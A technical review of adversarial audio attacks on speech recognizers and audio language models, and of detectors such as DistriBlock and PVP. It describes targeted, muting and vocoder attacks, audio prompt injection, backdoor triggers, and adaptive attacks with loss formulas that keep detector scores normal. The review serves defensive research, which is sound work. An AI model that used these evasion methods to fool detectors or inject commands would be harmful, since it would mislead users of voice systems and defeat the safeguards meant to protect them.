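An attacker has to make the wrong text likely while changing the sound only slightly. These two requirements suggest different answers to whether confidence scores will reveal the attack.

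The first half suggests that confidence may stay high, because a targeted attack raises the same probability that confidence scores come from. The targeted attack of Sadasivan and colleagues does this by minimizing the perplexity of the attacker's sentence. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right) = \frac{1}{\text{sequence confidence}}$$

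Sequence confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lowering the perplexity of the wrong sentence is the same as raising the confidence in it.

An attacker who keeps the change to the audio small may leave the recognizer with low confidence in the altered transcript. Suppose a person asks "what is the weather tomorrow" and the attacker wants the assistant to transcribe "open the garage door". With greedy decoding, "open" only has to be the most probable first word. A very small change might give "open" a probability of 0.40 and leave "what" at 0.35. The transcript would then begin with "open", and an attacker who cares most about staying unnoticed would not alter the audio further to raise that probability. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would flag the word.

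If the attacker keeps altering the audio until "open" has a probability of 0.97, it passes the same threshold. This usually requires a larger change to the sound, which the attacker can choose to accept. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) shows that an attacker on an image classifier can continue long after the wrong label has won, until its probability is practically 1. The attacker can also raise the raw scores of several labels together, which makes the winning label look doubtful even though its raw score is extreme. Confidence may therefore depend more on the attacker's preferences than on the strength of the attack.

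The recognizer's design may also affect confidence under attack. With a decoder, the first words of the attacker's sentence can raise the confidence in the later ones. This effect is weaker with CTC. None of the studies below compares confidence under attack across designs.

### Confidence scores measured under attack

The clearest case of confidence staying high comes from a different task, answering multiple-choice questions about videos. In *SOUNDBREAK* (January 2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues tested a model called VideoLLAMA2 on this task and altered only the soundtrack. Their strongest attack made 96.03% of the model's correct answers wrong. Across these successful attacks, average sequence confidence fell only from 0.930 to 0.850.

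The number comes from audio-visual question answering, and there are good reasons not to apply it directly to transcription. The pictures were unaltered, so the model may have answered from them with its usual confidence. The added sound was also far from subtle, with about four times the power of the original. Another attack in the same study, which succeeded 56.21% of the time, lowered confidence further, from 0.935 to 0.712. But when the model wrote free descriptions, which look more like transcripts, the strongest attack barely changed confidence, from 0.650 to 0.642.

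Hussain and colleagues conclude that monitoring the model's uncertainty would hardly detect such failures. This doesn't follow from the averages alone, because detection also depends on how much the scores vary. A threshold of 0.9 would separate normal answers from wrong ones well if nearly every normal answer scored close to 0.93 and nearly every wrong one close to 0.85, but not if both groups ranged from 0.5 to 1.

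They also added the sounds to audiobook speech and ran Whisper on it, but did not report Whisper's confidence. They conclude that recognizers respond mainly to how strong the distortion is, but their figures fit this poorly. Two of the sounds were about equally strong, at 1.8 and 1.0 decibels above the speech, yet one raised the WER by 96 points and the other by 10.

Sadasivan and colleagues did measure uncertainty in transcription and found the opposite. They added either random noise or computed noise to 2,000 four-second audiobook clips and had Qwen2-Audio transcribe them. The WER in the table is measured against the model's own transcript of the clean clip. The last column gives the share of clips with higher perplexity than 99% of the clean clips.

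| Added sound | WER | Mean perplexity | Above the 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.16 | 1% by definition |
| Quiet random noise | 21% | 1.25 | 5.65% |
| Quiet computed noise | 28% | 1.81 | 15.45% |
| Louder random noise | 21% | 1.35 | 17.15% |
| Louder computed noise | 55% | 10.26 | 62.75% |

A perplexity of 1.16 corresponds to a sequence confidence of 0.86, and one of 10.26 to about 0.10. A minority of clips with perplexities in the hundreds pulls the higher mean up, so it overstates the drop in confidence for most clips. With the louder computed noise, about 30% of the clips stayed below even the 95% limit. Some of these may have been transcribed correctly, but the study doesn't show how many were wrong, because it counts an attack as successful when the perplexity is high. An attack that produced a wrong transcript with a low perplexity would count as a failure. The limit also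 flagged 17.15% of the clips with louder random noise, so a high perplexity doesn't distinguish an attack from a noisy room.

Both of these attacks were untargeted, meaning they didn't try to make a particular wrong text likely, so they didn't test the first argument at its strongest. For targeted attacks, *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for separating altered from normal recordings on an older type of recognizer, which favours the second argument. But *DistriBlock* also describes an adaptive attack that still produced the attacker's sentence almost every time. Olivier and Raj, who have the most detailed results for Whisper, don't report confidence.

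The evidence so far suggests that uncertainty often rises when the attacker has no reason to keep it low, but not that it must rise when the attacker has a reason to.

### When there are no words to score

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. The attacker puts a short sound before the speech. Hussain and colleagues explain that this kind of attack imitates one of the recognizer's control tokens, here the one that ends a transcript. The same sound works on many recordings, so the attacker doesn't have to prepare a new one for each.

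Liao and colleagues ran this attack on the small version of Whisper and measured a WER of 99.52% on English audiobooks. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so nearly every word was missing.

An empty transcript has no words to score, so its average word confidence is undefined. A program that only checks whether any word scores below 0.8, for example, will accept it. Whisper's average log-probability doesn't help much either. If the end marker is the only token and has a probability of 0.99, the average is −0.01, far above the default threshold of −1.0. Checking for missing words with a voice activity detector should still work unless the attacker fools the detector too, so a team should run that check on empty transcripts as well.

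The muting attack is also fragile, at least in its original form. When Liao and colleagues removed the high frequencies before transcription, the WER was 7.52%, compared with 6.45% for unattacked speech filtered the same way. Recognizers retrained on altered recordings had a WER of about 6%. But the researchers prepared the attack only on the original Whisper, so these figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or the retraining.

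### Altered speech with no added noise

Most attacks add a faint noise to the recording, but the attack that Liao and colleagues published in June 2026 generates a completely new recording. A speech network turns the original into a series of vectors, the researchers alter the vectors slightly, and a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such vectors, produces the new speech. A defence therefore has no separate noise to remove.

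The attack is untargeted, and the researchers prepared it only on the small version of Whisper:

| Recognizer | WER under attack |
|---|---|
| Whisper-small, used to prepare the attack | 75.43% |
| Whisper-large | 52.96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 42.12% |
| HuBERT with CTC | 39.80% |

Without the attack, Whisper-small had a WER of 4.75%. The WER was only 6.6% when the researchers regenerated the speech but left out the part of the objective that aims at errors, so regeneration isn't the cause of the damage. The last two recognizers have a different design from Whisper, so a second recognizer from another family would also have made many mistakes. The WER doesn't show whether it would have made the same ones.

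Ten volunteers transcribed the altered recordings with a WER of 5.47% and heard no difference between the original and altered speech in 86% of pairs. In a small playback test with 100 utterances from three speakers, speech recognition had a WER of 78.23% on altered speech and 7.45% on normal speech.

Speech-quality predictors barely reacted. All three give scores of up to 5:

| Predictor | Original speech | Altered speech |
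|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| NISQA | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| UTMOS | 3.76 | 3.59 |

These predictors rate how speech sounds to people, and this speech did sound good, so the attack didn't fool them. But a team can't use them to tell which recordings are safe to transcribe. Liao and colleagues don't report the recognizers' confidence, so we don't know whether Whisper's confidence was low for its wrong transcripts.

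### Attacks on the scorer itself

An attacker can also alter a recording to change the quality score directly. In *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) attacked a version of DNSMOS that gives separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall impression. They tried to push each score to the opposite end of the scale, using changes that peaked at no more than about 3% of the recording's peak. In their main example, scores of 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 all fell to about 1.

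To test whether people could hear the changes, 35 participants listened to 30 pairs of recordings. One recording was altered in 21 of the pairs, and the other 9 pairs were identical recordings. At most 10 participants reported a difference in any pair. Two pairs reached that number, and one of them was an identical pair, so the reports were probably mostly guesses.

Retraining the predictor on altered recordings cut the average shift in its scores by more than half. But Lin and colleagues tested it only against alterations computed using the old predictor. They didn't test new alterations, which someone with a copy of the retrained predictor could compute.

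Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tested both directions of such an attack on 30 short recordings. In one, they tried to damage the speech as much as possible while keeping the predicted score high. UTMOS still gave high scores to speech that was badly degraded according to PESQ, an older measure that compares a recording with its clean original. A safeguard that relied on UTMOS would let such recordings through.

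In the other direction, they tried to lower the score of good speech without an audible change, which would make a safeguard reject recordings that are fine. This failed in the strict sense, because listeners rated all the altered versions clearly below the originals. The scores were still badly misleading:

| Recording | UTMOS score | Rating by 14 listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
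| With random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Altered to lower the score | 2.01 | 3.50 |

UTMOS scored the altered speech lower than the noisy speech, although listeners much preferred the altered speech. Lin and colleagues lowered DNSMOS scores by a larger amount, using changes that people couldn't reliably hear. UTMOS scores may be harder to lower, or Huang and Toda may have used a weaker attack. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

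### What this means for predicted error rates

A brief literature search found no published attacks on estimators that predict WER without a reference transcript, such as Fe-WER. Such attacks may still exist, and the lack of published ones is not evidence that these estimators are safe.

The DNSMOS and UTMOS results are a reason for concern about Fe-WER, which also uses neural networks to turn sound into a single number. Someone with a copy of Fe-WER could compute which small changes to the audio lower that number. Fe-WER's speech vectors come from HuBERT, and the vocoder attack disturbed a recognizer built on HuBERT without having been prepared on it. It is unknown whether disturbed vectors would raise or lower Fe-WER's prediction.

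But the quality predictors were easier targets in one respect. Lin and colleagues could alter a recording solely to move its score, because they didn't care how a recognizer would transcribe it. An attacker facing both a recognizer and Fe-WER needs a single change that produces the wrong transcript and a low predicted WER for it. Fe-WER takes both the transcript and the audio as input, and the attacker needs the estimator itself or something close to it. These conditions probably make the attack harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

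An attacker doesn't have to target a text-only scorer such as NoRefER separately, because it never checks the words against the sound. The effect on scorers that share a part with the recognizer is harder to predict. C-Whisper keeps Whisper's encoder unchanged, and the classifier of Javadi and colleagues reads the encoder of the audio language model it protects. An attack that corrupts the encoder's output therefore also corrupts the scorer's input. The corrupted vectors may look so unusual that the scorer reports a problem, or they may look like clear speech with different words. The first outcome seems more likely with the untargeted attack of Sadasivan and colleagues, which pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from normal, and the second with a targeted attack that imitates the attacker's sentence.

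## Detecting attacks from the recognizer's uncertainty

When an attacker changes a recording as little as possible, the recognizer's uncertainty about the false text may be high. A detector can look for this uncertainty in the token probabilities that the recognizer already computes.

In 2020, Däubener and colleagues tried this on a small recognizer limited to the digits 0 to 9. They altered 1,000 recordings to make it return digits they chose, and took the highest entropy in each recording as its score. The AUROC for telling altered from unaltered recordings was between 0.978 and 0.998, depending on the network and the strength of the attack. They also tried measures that compare several predictions for the same recording, using ensembles, dropout and a third kind of network. These measures were erratic; the variance between predictions, for instance, had an AUROC between 0.455 and 0.937.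 Entropy was the only measure that worked well on every network, and it needs just one prediction.

However, many of the attacks in this test had failed. On three of the four networks, the transcripts matched the attacker's digits with an accuracy of only 40% to 70%, so some of the audio the detector caught had confused the recognizer without producing the intended text. The test also didn't include any attempts to fool the detector.

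### Comparing a recording with unaltered speech

*DistriBlock* applies the idea to recognizers with full vocabularies. At each output step, the detector computes six properties of the distribution over tokens:

- the entropy
- the highest, lowest and median token probability
- two divergences, which measure how much the distribution changes before the next step

One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p^{(t)}_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at step $t$, then

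$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p^{(t+1)}\big) = \sum_i p^{(t)}_i \ln \frac{p^{(t)}_i}{p^{(t+1)}_i}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two and takes the mean. The researchers included the divergences because speech changes gradually, while an attacker's noise might make the output jump from step to step.

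The detector then pools each property over the utterance by taking its mean, median, maximum or minimum. Six properties and four ways of pooling give 24 possible scores.

The simplest version uses one score and a collection of unaltered recordings. It fits a normal distribution to the scores of those recordings, with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and flags a new recording whose score $s$ would be improbable under that distribution. This amounts to a limit $k$ on the distance from the mean:

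$$\frac{|s - \bar{s}|}{\sigma} > k$$

Suppose the mean entropy of unaltered recordings averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $k = 3$, the detector flags recordings above 0.35. It also flags those below 0.05, because such high certainty is improbable for an unaltered recording too.

This requires no attacked recordings, only scores from normal speech. A team can also set $k$ from unaltered speech alone by choosing how many false alarms it will accept. This is an advantage over a detector trained on known attacks, which may learn peculiarities of those attacks and miss new ones. However, the researchers did use attacked recordings to find which of the 24 scores works best.

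The median token probability, averaged over all steps, performed best, and mean entropy did almost as well. The median's success surprised the researchers, who say it has yet to be explained. It may work because the median rises sharply when probability shifts from the top token to the others. Suppose a recognizer has 5,000 tokens and all but the top one are equally likely. If the top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.6, the median probability becomes 400 times as large.

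More elaborate versions include an ensemble, in which three to nine simple detectors vote, and a small neural network that uses all 24 scores. The network, however, has to train on attacked recordings as well as unaltered ones, here 80 of each. Even the network adds only about 20 milliseconds per clip.

### Results when the attacker ignores the detector

The researchers tested seven recognizers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, including CTC models and attention encoder-decoders but not Whisper. For each recognizer and attack, the detectors had to separate 100 unaltered clips from 100 attacked ones, none longer than five seconds.

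Two of the attacks were targeted. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a small change to the audio that makes the recognizer output a sentence the attacker chose. The psychoacoustic attack also hides the change at frequencies where louder speech masks it. The other three attacks were untargeted. PGD uses full access to the recognizer to compute a damaging change, the genetic attack finds one by trial and error, and Kenansville removes weak frequencies from the recording.

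| Attack | AUROC, simple detector | AUROC, neural network | Attacks the simple detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W (targeted) | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.6% |
| Psychoacoustic (targeted) | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.7% |
| PGD (untargeted) | 0.866 | 0.796 | 43% |
| Genetic (untargeted) | 0.597 | 0.694 | 77% |
| Kenansville (untargeted) | 0.898 | 0.919 | 28% |

These figures are averages over the seven recognizers, with clean speech as the unaltered audio. When the unaltered clips contained background noise, the simple detector's AUROC for the C&W attack was still 0.970, so it does more than detect noise. It also did better than two older detectors, temporal dependency and noise flooding, which had AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.896 on clean speech.

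The C&W attack may be easy to detect because it keeps shrinking its change to the audio as long as the recognizer still outputs the attacker's sentence, so it tends to stop where that sentence scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

Detection works much less well on untargeted attacks. The researchers suggest that the genetic attack is hard to detect because it changes little of the text, with WERs between 18% and 44%. That can't be the whole explanation, because PGD made nearly every word wrong and was still missed. On the English transformer, the PGD transcripts had a WER of 102%, yet the simple detector caught none of the 100 attacked clips, using the same threshold that had caught all 100 C&W clips. The researchers consider untargeted attacks less threatening. That is true for a voice assistant that only accepts a few commands, but less so for a medical note, where a wrong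 dose can do harm even if the attacker didn't choose it.

The clips were also short, and each targeted attack replaced the whole sentence. In a longer recording, averaging could hide a brief attack. Suppose an attack raises the entropy from 0.20 to 1.20 for one second. In a five-second clip, the mean rises to 0.40, above the limit of 0.35 in the earlier example. In a one-minute dictation, it rises only to about 0.22. Scoring the dictation in short pieces would help but would also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

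### Rare attacks and false alarms

The test used equal numbers of attacked and unaltered clips. In real use, attacks are presumably rare, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If a service receives one million clips, 100 of them attacked, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, the flags are as follows:

| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 90 |
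| Unaltered | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is an attack. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clips that are attacked, $r$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so an AUROC of 0.989 says nothing about this problem.

A false alarm rate of 1% would also be optimistic for the simple detector at the thresholds the researchers used. *DistriBlock* reports an average false positive rate of about 1% for targeted attacks, but the counts in its appendix show that "positive" means unaltered, so the 1% is the share of attacks the detector missed. The actual false alarm rate averaged 12% on clean speech, ranging from 0% to 33% depending on the recognizer, and 20% on noisy speech. At 12%, the service would flag about 120,000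 unaltered clips, and only about 1 flag in 1,200 would be an attack even if the detector caught all 100 attacks.

Where possible, the researchers chose thresholds strict enough to let through at most about 1% of C&W attacks. A looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. For half of the flags in the example to be real attacks, though, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.009%, which is too low to establish with 100 unaltered clips. Even with no false alarms in 100 clips, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A team would need about 33,000 unaltered clips with no false alarms to be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than 0.009%.

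The service can raise fewer false alarms by checking only the transcripts that an attacker would want. Suppose 10,000 of the million clips contain a sensitive command, such as making a payment or unlocking a door, and all 100 attacks are among them. With the original rates of 90% and 1%, the detector raises 90 correct flags and 99 false alarms. Asking those 189 users to confirm the command is a small burden. This doesn't work where any sentence could be a target, as in captions or court records.

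### When the attacker knows about the detector

The researchers also built an adaptive attack, meant to produce the attacker's sentence and a normal uncertainty score at the same time. An ordinary targeted attack minimizes a loss $l$ that combines two aims, making the recognizer return the chosen sentence and keeping the change small. For the simple detector, the adaptive attack adds the distance between the clip's score and the average score of unaltered speech:

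$$l_{\text{adaptive}} = (1-\alpha)\, l + \alpha\, |\bar{s} - s|$$

In the main test, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3, started from clips that already fooled the recognizer, and adjusted them for another 1,000 steps. The recognizers still returned exactly the attacker's sentence for 97% to 100% of the clips.

The simple detector's average accuracy fell to 45.4%. Half of the clips were attacked, so guessing would give 50%. The other versions, each facing an attack built against it, did little better:

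| Detector under attack | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of a filter check, clean speech | Accuracy of a filter check, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.4% | 92–93% | 90–91% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 49.9% | 92–93% | 90–91% |
| Ensemble of 7 | 50.9% | 88–90% | 86–88% |
| Ensemble of 9 | 60.5% | 88–90% | 86–88% |
| Neural network | 54.1% | 97% | 95% |

The simple detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43 on every recognizer, and a value below 0.5 means that the attacked clips looked more normal than the unaltered ones. They did so because the attack pulls every score towards the average, while the scores of real speech vary around it. Flagging clips that are suspiciously close to the average wouldn't help for long, since an attacker could aim for a slightly different score each time.

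This required much more noise. Measured over short segments, the speech was on average 22 decibels stronger than the noise in the ordinary C&W attack, but about 1.5 decibels weaker than the noise in the adaptive attack on the simple detector. A listener would hear that noise but might take it for a bad recording. The study's ordinary noisy clips were nearly as bad, with speech only about 2 decibels stronger than the noise.

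### Filtering the noise and transcribing again

The researchers used this noise for another check. They removed frequencies above 7 kHz, then applied a program that estimates the noise level in each frequency band and suppresses sound below that level. The recognizer transcribed each clip before and after filtering, and a clip counted as attacked if its two transcripts differed more than normal. Learning how much difference is normal again required only unaltered speech.

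The check works because the filter removes some of the noise that carries the attack but leaves ordinary speech mostly intact. The table above gives ranges because the results depend on whether the researchers compared words or characters. The averages include one weak result, an accuracy of only 75% on the Mandarin transformer against the attack on the simple detector.

But the adaptive attack took only the uncertainty score into account, so the 92% to 97% for the simple detector and the neural network apply to an attacker who knows about the score but not the filter check. *DistriBlock* notes that filters of this kind become less effective once an attacker builds them into the attack. Such an attacker would look for a change that produces the same false sentence before and after filtering. The paper doesn't test whether that would require even more noise.

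The researchers conclude that an adaptive attack either remains detectable or becomes so noisy that filtering exposes it. One of their own additional experiments casts doubt on this. In it, the attack tried to make two scores look normal at once and kept the change much smaller:

| Recognizer | Speech above noise, ordinary attack | Speech above noise, quieter adaptive attack | AUROC of the simple detector |
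|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 | 22.2 dB | 21.9 dB | 0.523 |
| German wav2vec 2.0 | 20.6 dB | 17.6 dB | 0.444 |
| Mandarin transformer | 31.9 dB | 27.6 dB | 0.529 |

On these three recognizers, the detector did about as well as chance, although the noise was only 0.3 to 4.4 decibels louder than in the ordinary attack. The recognizers still transcribed the attacker's sentence nearly every time. The paper reports no filter result for these clips, and a filter that relies on the noise being loud may well miss them. The detector did better on the other four recognizers, with AUROCs between 0.763 and 0.870.

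Several other variants of the attack barely affected the detector, mostly because they reduced the noise too quickly. This is little reassurance because an attacker can try many settings and needs only one that works.

### Whisper and audio language models

There seems to be no published test of an uncertainty-based attack detector on Whisper. The scores would be easy to compute, since *Pisets* already uses Whisper's token probabilities to mark doubtful words and anyone who runs the open model can read the full distributions. Some of the seven recognizers have an attention decoder like Whisper's, so it should be possible to apply the method to Whisper. But attacked audio may not make Whisper unusually uncertain, and the effect could differ between its versions.

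The muting attack would be particularly hard to detect, because when the recognizer immediately predicts the end marker with high confidence, there is only one distribution to score, and its entropy is close to zero. The simple detector would flag the recording only if such low entropy is rare in ordinary speech.

Newer work combines entropy with other evidence. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) runs a recognizer at several levels of numerical precision, rounding its internal numbers more or less coarsely. One version of the detector uses unaltered speech to fit a joint normal distribution to the mean entropy and a score for how much the outputs differ between precisions. An attack has to make the combination look normal to pass, so one with normal entropy could still be detected if its outputs differ.

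Some attacks can be detected by unusually low uncertainty. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the finished recognizer responds to a secret trigger sound. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a test that makes several copies of a recording, disturbs each one strongly and averages the entropy of the predictions. Ordinary speech gives varied and uncertain results, but with the trigger present the recognizer tends to keep producing the attacker's output, so the test flags recordings with unusually low entropy.

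Manipulated audio can also produce confident outputs in audio language models, which is further reason not to rely on high uncertainty to detect attacks. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied altered audio that makes such models follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, and found that it led to high-confidence outputs. This goal differs from producing a false transcript, but both kinds of attack work by making chosen output tokens likely.

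They then tested whether the model's output scores change when part of the audio is hidden. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much they hid. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of unaltered recordings. In the example with one million clips, even a 21% rate would produce about 210,000 false alarms. When they filtered or otherwise distorted the sound and compared output scores, the AUROC was below 0.6. The attack spreads its changes through the recording so that they resemble room echo, and Chen and colleagues think the distortions fail to remove these changes.

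Their best detector uses the model's attention weights instead of its uncertainty. These weights determine how much each part of the input influences the output, and the detector checks whether the audio has drawn attention away from the user's instruction. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its flags were correct. Against an attacker who knew about the detector and shifted the attention less, it caught 69%, and 90% of its flags were correct. Shifting the attention less lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

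## Detecting attacks by transcribing more than once

In the earlier example, an attacker made "open" the most probable first word at 0.40, with "what" close behind at 0.35. That narrow lead holds for one recognizer and one exact waveform, and a small change to either may reverse it. Ordinary speech usually leaves a wider gap between the right word and its rivals, so a second transcription under slightly different conditions should come out much the same. A detector can therefore transcribe each recording twice and flag it if the transcripts differ too much:

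$$d\big(f(x),\, f'(x')\big) > t$$

Here $f(x)$ is the normal transcript. To get the second transcript, the detector changes the recording to $x'$, the recognizer to $f'$, or both. The difference $d$ is usually the WER of one transcript against the other, and the team sets the limit $t$ from unaltered speech. The comparison needs only text, so most versions also work with a commercial service that doesn't return its probabilities, though the customer pays for every extra transcription.

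### Changing the recording

Temporal dependency, a method from 2019, transcribes only the first part of a clip and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. If someone asks "what is the weather tomorrow", the first half should give "what is the", which matches the start of the full transcript. In an altered clip, the changes that produce "open the" may lie anywhere, because the encoder uses the whole recording, so cutting off the second half can destroy the attacker's sentence. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* reports an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96 for this method, depending on the recognizer, with one extra partial transcription per clip. The method failed completely on utterances of one or two words, which the researchers left out, although many voice assistant commands are that short.

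An attacker who knows about this check can try to make the whole clip transcribe as "open the garage door" and its first half as "open the". In 2020, a year after the temporal dependency detector was published, researchers published an attack designed to evade it.

Noise flooding, from 2018, adds increasing random noise to a clip until the transcript changes. The score is the amount of noise needed, which should be lower for altered clips. The number of transcriptions has no fixed limit, and the search took an average of 7.36 seconds per clip with a CTC recognizer on one graphics card. Noise flooding was also less accurate than temporal dependency on most recognizers, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.91.

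*WaveGuard*, from 2021, applies a signal transformation to the recording and compares the transcripts from before and after. Each transformation requires one more transcription. *DistriBlock*'s filter check is a similar method. Both are vulnerable because an attacker can often build the transformation into the attack.

Rebuilding the sound seems harder to attack than filtering it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes a defence that passes each recording through a vocoder before transcription. Even with an attack designed against both the vocoder and the recognizer, the transcripts stayed far from the attacker's phrase. But the newer attack by Liao and colleagues uses a vocoder to produce its altered speech, so a second vocoder may well preserve the alteration.

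Some attacks don't depend on a narrow lead. Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, altered speech without using any recognizer's internals. Their method finds sounds that people can't hear because louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask them. It then deletes these sounds or raises them to just below the level at which they would become audible. People hear no difference, but recognizers process the masked sounds too. The attack is untargeted, and it caused errors in DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's commercial service. *WaveGuard* was less effective at detecting it than at detecting two earlier attacks. One likely reason is that the method doesn't fit its alterations to a particular recognizer's output, so a small change in conditions is less likely to undo their effect.

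The same problem probably affects attacks designed to be played through a loudspeaker. They have to survive echo, room noise and a cheap microphone, which alter the audio much as these detectors do. This is a guess, because neither Sadasivan and colleagues nor *Imperio* included a comparison detector in their playback tests, but a team shouldn't assume that adding noise or filtering will catch such attacks.

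### Changing the recognizer

Another early detector, MVP-EARS, sends the same recording to several ready-made recognizers and compares their transcripts. It relies on attacks against one recognizer rarely working on another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* reports limited transfer between its two recognizers, DeepSpeech and a Transformer encoder-decoder. The method requires at least one more complete recognizer, whose errors must differ from the first one's, as they must when agreement between recognizers is used to estimate transcript quality.

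An attacker with copies of both recognizers can search for one change to the audio that fools both. A transferable untargeted attack like Wu and Rajan's doesn't need the copies, but it can still produce disagreement, since two recognizers that both fail will often output different wrong words. However, two recognizers also disagree about a mumbled sentence, so disagreement alone doesn't distinguish an attack from a bad recording.

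Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), which Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the same recognizer for each transcription and changes only its numerical precision. It uses three standard formats, FP32 (about seven significant digits), FP16 (about three) and BF16 (between two and three). Rounding shifts every raw score slightly, which should matter little for clear speech but may change the transcription when the highest-scoring sentence leads by only a small margin.

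The detector transcribes the clip at all $K$ precisions and averages the WER over every pair of transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{WER}\big(f_{p_i}(x),\, f_{p_j}(x)\big)$$

If two precisions give "open the garage door" and the third gives "open a garage", the three comparisons come to 0%, 50% and 50% when the four-word version is the reference, and the score is their average, 33%. The limit comes from a normal distribution fitted to unaltered clips, as in *DistriBlock*. The three runs together took 0.08 seconds per clip, about a ninetieth of the time noise flooding took. However, the team has to run the recognizer itself, because commercial services don't normally let customers choose the precision.

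The researchers trained four kinds of recognizer at each of the three precisions and attacked them with the two targeted attacks from the *DistriBlock* tests. The ranges below cover the three versions of each recognizer, on English audiobooks:

| Recognizer | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | *DistriBlock* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Older encoder-decoder | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
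| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

*DistriBlock* has the highest AUROC, or ties for it, on nine of the twelve recognizers. The table also includes a published test of uncertainty-based detection on Whisper, with an AUROC of at least 0.94, so the approach works there too when the attacker ignores the detector. PVP has the advantage of not needing the token probabilities.

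PVP's lower figures have a simple explanation. An altered clip that gives the same false sentence at all three precisions scores 0, exactly like nearly all ordinary clips. If a share $q$ of altered clips gives differing transcripts and ordinary clips all score 0, then the differing clips win every comparison, the rest tie, and

$$\text{AUROC} = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

With the psychoacoustic attack on the FP32 Transformer, the attacker's sentence changed in 7% of clips at FP16 and about 29% at BF16. If $q$ is 0.29, the AUROC should be about 0.64, which is what the researchers measured. The sentence stayed the same at BF16 in roughly seven in ten clips, so PVP could not detect those attacks at any threshold.

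The second transcript can also be wrong when the two disagree. When the researchers attacked the FP32 version of the CTC recognizer and transcribed the clips at BF16, 83% of the clips no longer produced the attacker's exact sentence. But the WER against that sentence was only 26%, so about three quarters of the attacker's words remained. The safeguard therefore has to hold the clip back rather than use the second transcript.

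The researchers also suggest choosing the precision at random for each request, which needs only one transcription. The attack then failed to produce the attacker's exact sentence on 12% to 66% of the English clips. This is weak protection if the attacker can try again, because with three precisions, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three attempts runs at the precision the clip was made for.

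### When the attacker prepares for every reading

To defeat PVP, the attacker can search for a change that works at all three precisions. PVP compares finished transcripts, and because decoding gives no gradient, the attacker can't directly compute how to lower the score. The researchers got around this by averaging the ordinary attack's loss over the precisions:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| + c \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_{p_k}(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{attacker}}\big)$$

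Here $\delta$ is the change to the audio, $L$ measures how far the recognizer is from writing the attacker's sentence, and $c$ sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change quiet. If the recognizer writes the attacker's sentence at every precision, the transcripts agree and the score is 0. The same method applies to several recognizers, filters or clip lengths.

It worked every time on German recordings. The researchers also tested two ways to combine PVP with the mean entropy that *DistriBlock* uses. One joins PVP's score to the mean entropy, and the other uses the mean entropy at each of the three precisions.

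| Detector, German CTC recognizers | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Speech above noise, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| *DistriBlock* | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| PVP score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy at three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

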